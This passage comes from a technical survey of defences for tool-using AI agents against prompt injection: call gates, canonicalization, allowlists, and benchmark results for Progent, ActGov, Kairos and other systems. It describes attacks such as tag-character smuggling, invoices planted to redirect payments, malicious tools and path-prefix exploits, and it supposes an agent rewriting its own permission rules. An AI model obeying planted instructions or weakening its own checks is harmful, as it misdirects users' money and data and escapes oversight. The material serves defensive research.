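*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a system of signed permits for agent actions, tests this failure. When a direct alternative path is open, the harmful effect occurs even though every permit check on the normal path works correctly.

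Finding every path from agent to system is hard, even for the person who built the system. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway inside an operating system for agents. Its author originally claimed that all 123 paths went through a check, then withdrew the claim. A recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, 43 of which had a check.

A call can also pass through the checkpoint without revealing its effect. If the assistant asks to run a script named `monthly_report.py`, the dispatcher receives the name but not the contents. Joos tested this with Drift, a defence that compares each tool call with a plan made from the user's request. Drift cut the success rate of ordinary prompt injections to 34%, but it stopped none of the 255 attacks hidden in a malicious tool, a planted script or a project's own test files. One malicious tool checked a code change, as its description said, but also deleted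 a system password file.

The remedy is to check actions closer to where they take effect. AgentBouncer checks requests to the operating system, while *Kairos* runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks the file and network operations that leave it. At these levels, a tool call and a script produce the same kind of event. The check must still happen before the effect. Joos also tested AgentSentinel, which examines events after they occur and kills the process responsible. In 24 of 340 attacks, the full damage still occurred.

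Lower checkpoints have less information about what an action means. To the operating system, installing a package and sending stolen data can both look like an encrypted connection to an address. AgentBouncer has to route traffic through a proxy to recover the web address and contents of each request. Checking the call is probably enough for a payment tool that does one thing, if the company trusts the tool's code, but a tool that can run any command needs a lower checkpoint as well.

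### Outside the agent's control

Separate code that the model cannot skip has to check each tool call before it runs. A line in the system prompt such as "never pay an unregistered account" cannot serve as this check, because a planted instruction may override it.

Separate code is not enough if the agent can edit the rules. A coding agent with write access to its own settings folder could add a rule that allows everything. *Agenra* (2026) avoids this by fixing the rules at the start of the task, so no tool response can rewrite them later. Joos runs the agent's tools in a container separate from AgentBouncer. A Strands hook runs inside the agent's own program, so a command tool that can write to that program's files could weaken the hook before the program next starts.

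The model can also control the facts that a rule uses. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent drafts replies to customers, and the policy lets it send a reply only if a confidence value is at least 0.9. The rule is in the right place, but the model proposes that value as one of the call's arguments, so an injected instruction to report high confidence would satisfy the rule. The invoice check is stronger because the true account number comes from the register, which the model cannot write to.

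### When a check breaks

Checks can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a reviewer timing out or returning an answer the software cannot read. A check *fails closed* if it then refuses the call and *fails open* if it lets the call through. An attacker can bypass a check that fails open by crashing or overloading it.

Strands Agents gives developers three settings for errors in a handler. The default, "throw", passes the error on and blocks execution. "Deny" records the error and refuses the call, and "proceed" records it and carries on. The documentation labels "proceed" as fail-open and recommends it only when availability matters more than enforcement. *Kairos* treats a failed call to the reviewer or an unreadable answer as a refusal.

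The dispatcher above runs a call only if the verdict is exactly "allow", whereas the AWS sample treats any response as safe unless it contains the one value that signals an objection. The difference matters only when the service returns something unexpected, because the dispatcher then won't run the call, while the AWS sample treats the response as safe.

A check that fails closed stops the agent from making tool calls whenever the check is down. If the reviewer is down on the last day of the month, the assistant can't pay anyone, and the clerk will be tempted to switch the check off.

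### Changes between check and use

The software must run exactly what it checked. If another program overwrites a script after the dispatcher approves it, the approved filename leads to different code. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The dispatcher can prevent it by running its own saved copy of the script, or by recording a digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it again just before running it.

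AgentBouncer has a mild form of the problem because it reuses earlier decisions to save time. If an attacker rewrites a script after AgentBouncer has allowed it to run, the stored decision also allows the new version. Joos points out that the new script still needs permission to delete a file or contact a server, which AgentBouncer checks separately. Reused decisions wrongly allowed access to a critical resource in 2 of the 340 attacks.

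The arguments of a call can also change after a check. Strands Agents allows any hook to rewrite the arguments or swap the tool, and hooks run one after another. If one hook approves the account number and a later hook rewrites it, the payment goes to an account that nobody checked. The "transform" decision carries the same risk because, according to Strands Agents, it changes the call in place and only later handlers receive the new version. The simplest precaution is to run the security check last.

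The state can also go out of date. Agentao's published pseudocode decides on all the calls in one model reply before it runs any of them, and only then updates the state. With a limit of €5,000 a day, two payments of €3,000 in the same reply would each pass. *Agenra* prevents this by counting each call against the quota before the tool runs, which is why the dispatcher above records the call before executing it. The state can also change while a call waits for approval, so the dispatcher should check the history again when the answer arrives.

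### Which policies a gate can enforce

Even a checkpoint that meets all these conditions cannot enforce every policy. In 2000, Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. "Never pay an account outside the register" is one example. Such a monitor cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a ledger entry", because however long the entry has been missing, the agent could still make it.

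Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a stronger kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can hold back an action and release it later. It can enforce the ledger rule by holding each payment until the agent proposes the matching entry, then releasing both.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray requires a gate to be *sound*, so it never lets a violation through, and *transparent*, so it never alters a run that obeys the policy. The main theorem assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every factual question in the policy. Under that assumption, a gate can meet both requirements only if the policy is a safety property and a program can tell, from the actions so far, whether the next one would break the policy.

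The ledger rule fails this test. The gate cannot reverse a payment if the ledger entry never comes, and blocking the payment may disrupt an agent that would have made the entry. Letting the gate rewrite calls does not help. A company can still adopt a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as refusing a new payment until every earlier one has an entry, which leaves at most one payment unrecorded.

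Ray also proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever refuse anything. A program can always determine this, though possibly slowly, if the language's counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. Such a language can still express spending caps per recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

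### Holding actions instead of refusing them

*Kairos* recovers some of the edit automaton's power by delaying when an action becomes irreversible. Suppose a web guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Such programs are common and useful, but they can also be used to plant malicious code. *Kairos* writes the program to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. If the program then tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the transfer and the reviewer discards the program.

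On AgentDojo, *Kairos* cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks. A strict version that refused everything it could not confirm as safe under the policy stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so these results measure the quality of the decisions but not whether an agent could bypass the virtual machine.

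Fixed rules alone reduce coding agents' task success even more. When Joos removed AgentBouncer's language model and denied everything outside its general list of permitted operations, no attack succeeded, but task success fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. The agent could no longer change the project's files.

Holding actions also has limits. *Kairos* can delay a message whose reply the agent does not need, but it must decide at once about a request for a web page. Later steps may also depend on a held action that has not yet happened. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks kept 90% of their usefulness when the agent continued past one held action, and 62% when it continued past two or more.

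### When the gate relies on judgement

Many policies depend on facts that no program can establish with certainty. For example, enforcing "Do not email personal data to strangers" requires recognising personal data. Ray treats this as a trade-off between missing violations and blocking legitimate calls. For a single decision with given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongful blocking. Combining several judges that use the same information cannot lower that minimum.

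A gate can make better decisions if it knows where an instruction came from, but only if the model judging the call can use that information. Ray gave models pairs of identical tool calls, one prompted by the user and the other, unauthorised, by a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, which is close to chance.

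Ray also gives a method for setting a judge's threshold to keep the chance of any violation during a task below a target. For a task of 20 calls and a target of 5%, the simplest version must keep misses to 0.25% per violating call. The guarantee requires future violations to resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker has an incentive to make them differ. When Ray added a short claim of prior approval to the text, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

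The method can also meet its target by blocking everything. Ray tried it on 23 judges, using 97 harmless instructions and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo. With a target of 5% misses, every judge had to block every instruction. This was probably unavoidable with so small a sample, because with about 17 attack examples in each half of the data, the method's allowance for sampling error alone exceeds 5%. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

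Ray then ran an agent through 949 attack episodes without a gate and with each of two model-based gates:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 25.4% | – |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 3.2% | 24.3% | 12% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | 0.4% | 18.0% | 78% |

The smaller model's gate stopped more than 90% of the successful attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a quarter. Ray attributes the protection to overblocking. The larger model's gate was much less disruptive, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The agent was already weak without a gate, so a more capable one might lose more completed tasks.

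Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a paired test of 389 cases, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate in place. The other gate prevented 29 attacks, while 22 succeeded only with it in place. Ray takes this as proof that refusals alter the agent's later behaviour, but chance could explain some of these cases if the agent's output varies from run to run.

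Ray's theoretical argument for the same point does not depend on these counts. Two agents can behave identically when nothing is blocked, but after a refusal one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without a gate look the same for both, so a team that tests its judge only on old logs does not know how well the gate will work and has to run the agent with the gate switched on to find out.

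## Canonicalizing inputs and arguments

Canonicalization converts equivalent inputs into one standard form. Some agent developers apply it to emails and web pages before the model reads them, hoping to break planted instructions. This mainly stops attacks that depend on a disguise or on exact wording. Others standardize the arguments of a proposed tool call, such as a file path or an account number, before the dispatcher checks them, which makes every later check more reliable.

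### Unicode normalization

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often allows several ways of writing the same thing. "Ç" can be a single character or a plain C followed by a separate cedilla. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), such *canonically equivalent* versions should always look and behave alike. *Compatibility equivalence* is a looser relation between characters that may look different, such as "¼" and "1/4", or a full-width Latin letter and an ordinary one. The standard defines four normalization forms:

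| Form | Equivalents it merges | Accented letters become |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | A letter plus separate accents |
| NFC | Canonical | One character where possible |
| NFKD | Canonical and compatibility | A letter plus separate accents |
| NFKC | Canonical and compatibility | One character where possible |

Normalization makes equivalent strings identical. The software splits each character as far as it can and sorts the accents into a fixed order. NFC and NFKC then recombine letters and accents.

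Joining two normalized strings can produce a string that is not normalized, because an accent at the start of the second may attach to the last letter of the first. Software that builds a prompt or a file path from pieces should normalize the finished string.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms deletes zero-width characters or replaces a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin letter it resembles, so a filter needs extra rules for both.

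### Invisible and encoded text

Unicode also has a block of invisible *tag characters*, which a few flag emoji use, such as Scotland's. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email that looks harmless but contains an instruction in tag characters to delete the user's inbox. A language model may read and obey it. According to *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), the researcher Rehberger showed that prompts hidden in tag characters could lead Microsoft Copilot to leak data.

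A filter can delete these characters, but AWS shows that one pass may not be enough. Java stores each tag character as two halves, so deleting one can join stray halves on either side of it into a new tag character. AWS's corrected filter also deletes stray halves and repeats until a pass changes nothing.

A canonicalizer should be *idempotent*, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing: f(f(x)) = f(x). Otherwise, text that has passed a check may change when another component canonicalizes it again.

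*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, applies five steps to untrusted text:

1. Replace control characters with a visible symbol.
2. Remove characters that override the direction in which text is displayed.
3. Remove zero-width characters.
4. Mark any line that starts with a speaker label, such as "system" or "user", as quoted content.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the text cannot close the quotation block around it.

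The order matters. If another component strips zero-width characters after step 5, it undoes that step.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned version and logging whatever the filter removed. A supplier has little reason to put long runs of invisible characters in an invoice, so finding them is itself a warning sign.

Attackers can also encode an instruction, for example in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports tests of an input scanner for agent payments. The scanner detected lookalike letters, zero-width characters and full-width letters. It missed Base64 and the percent-encoding of web addresses because it did not decode them first, and it only partly detected identifiers split across several fields. The tests did not cover text with several layers of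 encoding, for which the paper proposes decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result at every level.

### Tests of text normalization

For *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a collection of 6,200 pages in the style of social media. They tested how often language models followed instructions hidden in various ways while answering questions from the pages. Unicode normalization here means NFKC plus the removal of control characters, and HTML sanitization means removing hidden parts of the page. "All defences" also requires the model to cite a passage for every sentence it writes.

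| Where the instruction is | No defence | Unicode normalization | HTML sanitization | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 4.2% |
| Hidden sections | 34.0% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 29.3% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 5.1% |
| Average | 24.9% | 21.3% | 13.1% | 4.7% |

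Normalization stopped about two-thirds of the zero-width attacks and had almost no effect on the others. It is still worth having because it added only 5 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second.

Guo and Wei also tried attacks on real web pages. With normalization alone, 19.1% of the original attacks and 22.2% of the adapted ones succeeded. Of the attacks that worked despite the defences, 49% were plainly visible instructions in the body of the page.

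### Retokenization and paraphrase

Other defences include *retokenization*, which splits the text into different tokens, and paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites it. Either can break an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey, qualitatively rates retokenization as highly effective against adversarial inputs and paraphrasing as moderately effective.

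Researchers first proposed paraphrasing in 2023 as a defence against attacks that added strings of gibberish to a request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on attacks that try to make an agent leak a passport number. On Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, paraphrasing cut the attacks' success rates from 82–99% to 0–40%. The defence did much worse on Gemini 2.0, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

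They also tested *spotlighting*, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. Their version inserts a special token every eight characters. They found that this version works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, so in practice it is a form of retokenization. They expect it to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can stand for a whole word.

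On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues used three automated methods to write attacks. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write natural language. "Fixed" attacks were optimized against an undefended model, and "adaptive" attacks against the model with the defence in place. The table gives the success rate of the best attack that each method found:

| Attack method | No defence | Paraphrase, fixed | Paraphrase, adaptive | Spotlighting, fixed | Spotlighting, adaptive |
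|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 77.4% | 95.2% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Paraphrasing works well against random-looking tokens, which a rewrite seldom reproduces. It does little against TAP, whose instructions keep their meaning when reworded. Beam Search and Actor Critic were less successful when adapted to the paraphraser, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave these search methods poor feedback. An attacker who knows about the paraphraser could still use the unadapted attack, so the result does not mean that paraphrasing is safer against such an attacker.

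Results were better for attacks that imitate the document around them. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, planted text such as a fake analyst's comment that argued for a lower risk rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote each document before the agent read it:

| Agent's model | No defence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
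| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 3.3% |

Pai explains that rewriting removes the authoritative tone but keeps the facts. Financial documents were the hardest to protect. With paraphrasing, attacks on them still succeeded 3.3% to 13.3% of the time, though each figure comes from only 30 trials. The attacker did not adapt to the paraphraser and was trying to make the agent's answer reach a wrong conclusion, so the test doesn't show how often a paraphrased instruction would still trigger a payment.

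The defender also has to rewrite the right text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested paraphrasing the user's question as a defense against attacks that tune a planted document so that the search system will find it. Paraphrasing substantially reduced the attack's success on only two datasets, and the attack recovered when the attacker anticipated the paraphrase.

### Five steps for arguments

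The arguments of a tool call are easier to standardize than prose because each has a known type and purpose. The dispatcher can handle them in five steps:

1. **Decode once.** Undo any encoding, such as `%2F` for a slash in a web address.
2. **Normalize.** Put the result into one standard spelling.
3. **Resolve.** Find the real file, server, account or mailbox that the argument refers to.
4. **Validate.** Check that object against the policy.
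5. **Execute.** Give the tool the resolved object, not the model's original text.

The details depend on the argument:

| Argument | Normalize | Resolve to |
|---|---|---|
| File path | Standard separators and Unicode form | The file's location after following all links |
| Web address | Lower-case host name, standard encoding | The server that will receive the request, including after a redirect |
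| Account number | No spaces, capital letters only | The account that will receive the money |
| Email recipient | Address without the display name | Every mailbox that will receive the message, including members of a mailing list |
| Command | Program name and separate arguments | The program file that will run |

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists checking an input before canonicalizing it as *CWE-180*, because the check misses data that becomes invalid only after conversion. For example, a program that searches for slashes will not find one in `%2F`, but the slash appears when another component decodes the text.

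MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice. A string may have two layers of encoding, and if the dispatcher removes one and the tool removes the other, the tool acts on text that nobody checked.

This rule applies to a dispatcher, which has to determine what one particular tool will do and so must decode exactly as often as that tool would. The advice to scan text repeatedly until no encoding remains has a different purpose, which is to catch anything a model might be able to read, since a model may decode several layers.

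### A path check that fails

Suppose the office assistant may read files only in `/work/invoices`. A simple check accepts any path that begins with those characters. A better one resolves the path first and then compares whole directory names:

```
root = resolve("/work/invoices")
path = resolve(proposed_path)
allowed = path == root or path.startswith(root + "/")
```

The two checks give these results:

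| Proposed path | Resolved path | Text prefix | Resolved path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/invoices/march.pdf` | Unchanged | Accept | Accept |
| `/work/invoices/../payroll/pay.csv` | `/work/payroll/pay.csv` | Accept | Refuse |
| `/work/invoices-private/tax.pdf` | Unchanged | Accept | Refuse |
| `/work/invoices/latest.pdf`, a link to the payroll file | `/work/payroll/pay.csv` | Accept | Refuse |

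The two dots mean "go up one directory", so the second path leads out of the permitted folder. Resolving the third path changes nothing, and only the slash added to `root` distinguishes `invoices-private` from `invoices`. The dispatcher should open the resolved file itself and pass the open file to the tool, because a link can change after the check.

Released agent software has contained both kinds of mistake. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checked whether a file was inside the working directory by comparing text prefixes, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025). An attacker could reach files outside it if there was another directory whose name began with the working directory's name, or if the attacker could create one. The attacker also had to get untrusted text into the agent's context. Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw, and users with automatic updates received the fix automatically,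 according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025).

OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) records the same prefix flaw in the reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes how links inside a permitted directory could give access to files elsewhere. Updated versions of the server fixed both flaws in July 2025.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) gives the Claude Code flaw a severity score of 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 and rates its attack complexity as Low. The attack needs a similarly named directory, but that counts under attack requirements, so the faulty check did not raise the complexity rating. A correct check removes this route of attack altogether.

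### When two parsers disagree

A check also fails if it interprets a string differently from the program that acts on it. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. If the same field name appears twice, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so the dispatcher could approve the printing firm's account while the payment software pays the attacker's. This can happen even if neither program has a bug in the ordinary sense, because the JSON standard doesn't specify how to handle duplicate names.

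Web addresses cause a similar problem when two libraries read different parts of an unusual address as the server's name. AWS reports that models and the software around them can also interpret the same characters very differently. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that the safety filter and the production model tokenize invisible and lookalike characters in the same way.

The best remedy is to parse the call only once. The dispatcher can reject ambiguous input, such as a repeated field, and then build a new message from the values it has checked. The tool never receives the original string, so it cannot interpret that string differently.

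Canonicalization is hardest with a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Before running a command, the shell may replace variables with their values, expand wildcards into lists of files, and insert the output of another command. One line can also contain several commands. The result depends on the current directory, the machine's settings and which files exist at that moment. To determine exactly what a line would do, a dispatcher would have to imitate the shell completely, and sometimes run part of the line first.

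A typed tool such as `read_invoice(number)` avoids most canonicalization problems because it accepts only a single whole number, which can be written in few ways and can't contain hidden commands. If an agent needs to run programs, the dispatcher can start them directly, without a shell, and pass the arguments as a list. Each program still interprets its arguments by its own rules. A Python interpreter, for example, can accept an entire script as one argument.

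### The invoice with the planted line

Text normalization does not change the planted line in the printing firm's invoice if the attacker wrote it in ordinary English. According to the Unicode Consortium, all four Unicode normalization forms leave ASCII text (basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation) unchanged. Paraphrasing might weaken the instruction, but it has to preserve the account number, because the assistant needs account numbers from legitimate invoices.

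Nagaraja and Bahsi rate attack complexity as High when canonicalization is in place, which overstates its protection against the invoice attack. A filter may reliably stop an instruction written in invisible characters, but the attacker can write the same instruction in visible ones. The attack's complexity therefore stays Low, and its exploitability score stays at 3.89.

Canonicalizing the proposed account number is more useful, because it makes the comparison with the supplier register reliable. Without it, an exact comparison would still refuse the attacker's account, but it would also refuse the printing firm's real account whenever the invoice showed the number with spaces. Canonicalization therefore mainly prevents wrongful refusals when the list contains permitted accounts, but it is essential to security when the list contains forbidden ones, because a forbidden number written in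 an unusual format would otherwise get through.

### Damage to legitimate text

Canonicalization can change what a text means. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC turns 10⁹ into 109, and 2¼ hours on an invoice into 21/4 hours. The consortium recommends these forms mainly for restricted domains such as identifiers, where the loss of information matters less. NFC is safer for ordinary documents.

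Removing invisible characters causes problems for some languages and symbols. Persian uses a zero-width character to separate parts of a word, and many emoji use one to join several symbols into a single picture. AWS acknowledges that its filter turns some regional flags into plain black ones. Its Java sample checks only the last 16 bits of a character's code point when it looks for unpaired surrogates (stray halves of characters stored in two parts), so it would mistakenly delete about 2,000 rare Chinese characters.

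Even minor normalization can break a program or test that contains unusual characters on purpose. If a coding agent reads a normalized copy of a file and writes it back, it may alter lines the user never asked it to change. Its edits may also fail because the normalized text doesn't match the original file. The software can keep the original and apply only the agent's intended changes to it, but it must then track which characters in the two versions correspond.

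Paraphrasing carries a greater risk of losing details, though the tests found little harm. Pai reports that all three agents completed more legitimate tasks with paraphrasing than without it, and that it added one or two seconds per document. Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality in email summaries, but they caution that their data may not include complicated or detailed enough text. They also note that the main model cannot start until the paraphrase is ready, whereas some other filters can run alongside the model.

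Paraphrasing may introduce errors into detailed text such as an invoice. Comparing the account number with the register will catch a changed digit, but it won't catch an amount changed from €2,400 to €4,200, so the payment software should take the amount from the original document.

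## Allowlists for tasks, tools and arguments

An allowlist lists what an agent may do, and the dispatcher rejects everything else. It can cover whole tasks, the tools allowed for each task, the arguments allowed for each tool, or the arguments allowed given the current contents of the company's database. Finer lists stop more attacks, but writing them requires knowing more about the task.

### Four levels for the invoice

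For the clerk's request to pay the printing firm, an allowlist at each level might look like this. A call must satisfy all four.

```
1. Tasks      allow pay_supplier_invoice, answer_supplier_question
2. Tools      allow read_mail, lookup_supplier, make_payment
3. Arguments  make_payment: currency == "EUR" and amount <= 5000
4. Database   make_payment: account == register[task.supplier].account
```

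The attacker wants the assistant to pay €2,400 into the wrong account:

| Level | Example of what it refuses | Altered payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Opening a new bank account | Passes |
| Tools | Sending mail during a payment task | Passes |
| Arguments | A payment of €50,000 | Passes |
| Database | A payment to any account except the printing firm's | Refused |

The first three levels cannot stop the altered payment because it has the same task, tool, currency and amount as the real one. The third level could stop it if someone copied the printing firm's account number into the rule, but the rule would block legitimate payments as soon as the firm changed banks. A list of all suppliers' accounts would keep the money from the attacker, but it would still let the assistant pay the wrong supplier.

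The coarser levels are still useful. If the assistant has no tool for sending email, a planted instruction cannot make it email the payroll file to a stranger, regardless of the finer rules on payments.

### Who writes the list

Developers can write rules before they release the agent. They know the tools and the database but not what a particular user will ask for, so their rules tend to be general, such as "pay only registered accounts".

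A compiler can turn a company's existing written rules for staff into checks. *JevAct*, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), uses Claude Opus 4.6 for this. For each tool that changes data, the model uses the company's policy to write a Python function, a set of yes/no questions, and a rule that combines the answers. The function checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. During the task, a separate model answers the questions, such as whether the customer asked for the change.

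The compiler can easily misinterpret a policy. When it turned a telephone company's troubleshooting guide into a checklist, it treated "enable roaming" as settled if the customer was not travelling, even when nobody had asked whether they were. The prompt now includes an instruction not to treat a condition as ruled out if nobody has discussed it.

The third option is for a model to write a new allowlist for each request before the agent opens any mail or web page. The model's only input at that point is the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker who controls the inbox cannot influence the list. But the model also lacks facts in the inbox that many tasks depend on.

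### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes this third approach. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. The software applies "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and continues with the task.

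The initial policy is often too narrow. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the policy permits only a search for that email. Once the agent reads the email, it needs more tools, because the list calls for summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account.

Progent handles such changes in four steps:

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the tool's result.
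2. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the calls that the old and new policies allow.
4. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one also allowed, it takes effect automatically. If it allows even one additional call, it needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is automatic only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*. A person can approve expansions, or the operator can set Progent to accept or refuse them all.

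This guarantee does not prevent the attack in the invoice case. When the clerk makes the request, the model does not have the printing firm's account number, so its first policy might allow a payment to any account. Suppose the assistant then reads the doctored invoice, and the model restricts payments to the account number on it. The new policy allows fewer calls than the first, so it takes effect without approval, even though it allows the attacker's account and blocks the printing firm's.

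If the assistant had looked up the supplier first, the policy would contain the correct number, and switching to the attacker's number would count as an expansion. Progent's conditions refer only to arguments and fixed values, so they cannot query the register. A developer would need to put the approved numbers in a fixed rule or add a separate database check.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for the invoice could be:

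```
rule @check_payee
trigger make_payment
check !is_registered_account
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule stops any payment to an unregistered account. `is_registered_account` is an ordinary Python function, so it can look up the account in the register. Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can trigger a question to the user, a different action, or an instruction for the model to reconsider.

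AgentSpec as a whole works as a blocklist because it runs every call that no rule matches. A new tool is therefore unrestricted until someone writes a rule for it. The payment rule is an allowlist, but only for one argument of one tool.

### ActGov

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) converts each proposed call into a fixed set of records before applying any rules. The software fills in some records directly, such as whether the task permits the tool. A model fills in others by choosing from short lists, such as labelling an account number as a "payment payee" and its origin as "untrusted injected content". Records in a third group are logical combinations of existing ones.

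The rules have three layers. Task permissions list the tools and resources a task needs. Hard invariants, such as a ban on deleting anything unless the user's request calls for it, apply to every task. Procedural obligations require approval or some other condition in uncertain cases, for example when the model has made up the value of an argument. A call runs only if it satisfies all three layers.

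A model drafts the rules in advance from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and documented past failures. A solver then checks whether each draft would accept any combination of records that breaks a stated safety requirement, but it cannot determine whether the records are true. Because the clerk asked the assistant to pay the invoice, a model might label the invoice a "trusted task artifact", another permitted origin, and the attacker's account number could then look legitimate.

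The three systems differ in how much they leave to a model:

| | Progent | AgentSpec | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules refer to | Tool names and arguments | Events and Python checks | Records with fixed sets of values |
| If no rule matches | Refuses the call | Runs the call | Refuses the call if it is outside the task's permissions, otherwise runs it |
| Who writes the rules | A model for each request, plus optional fixed rules | Developers, or a model in advance | A model in advance, with human review |
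| A model's role during the task | Proposes policy changes | None, unless a rule calls on it | Fills in some records |

### Attack success and benign task success

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents did ordinary tasks about as well as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every policy expansion.

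Most of Progent's protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy. With no later updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. A filter that selects tools for each task but ignores arguments stopped fewer attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks, because it must either remove a tool entirely or leave it unrestricted.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. For ActGov, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. Each cell gives benign task success, then attack success:

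| Benchmark and model | No defence | Progent | ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7%, 6.9% | 65.3%, 0.4% | 71.4%, 0% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7%, 3.1% | 51.0%, 0.2% | 73.5%, 0% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8%, 6.1% | 81.6%, 0.8% | 75.5%, 0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3%, 3.6% | 38.8%, 0% | 61.2%, 0% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7%, 4.6% | 15.0%, 1.1% | 66.7%, 0.4% |
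| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0%, 3.6% | 20.0%, 2.9% | 61.7%, 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7%, 8.6% | 21.7%, 1.4% | 60.0%, 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7%, 11.1% | 3.3%, 1.8% | 43.3%, 0.7% |

Policies based on the user's request are weak when a task takes its targets from text the agent reads later. AgentDyn's tasks do this, and Progent's poor results on them are consistent with that weakness. However, the team behind a rival system ran this test, and Progent's results depend on how its operator handles expansions.

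ActGov had an advantage because its rules came from the same benchmark, with the same tools, as the tests. The attacks were also weak. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, they succeeded 6.1% of the time without ActGov and never with it, but ActGov also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 12 percentage points. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for an assistant that can make payments, but not for one that only sorts mail.

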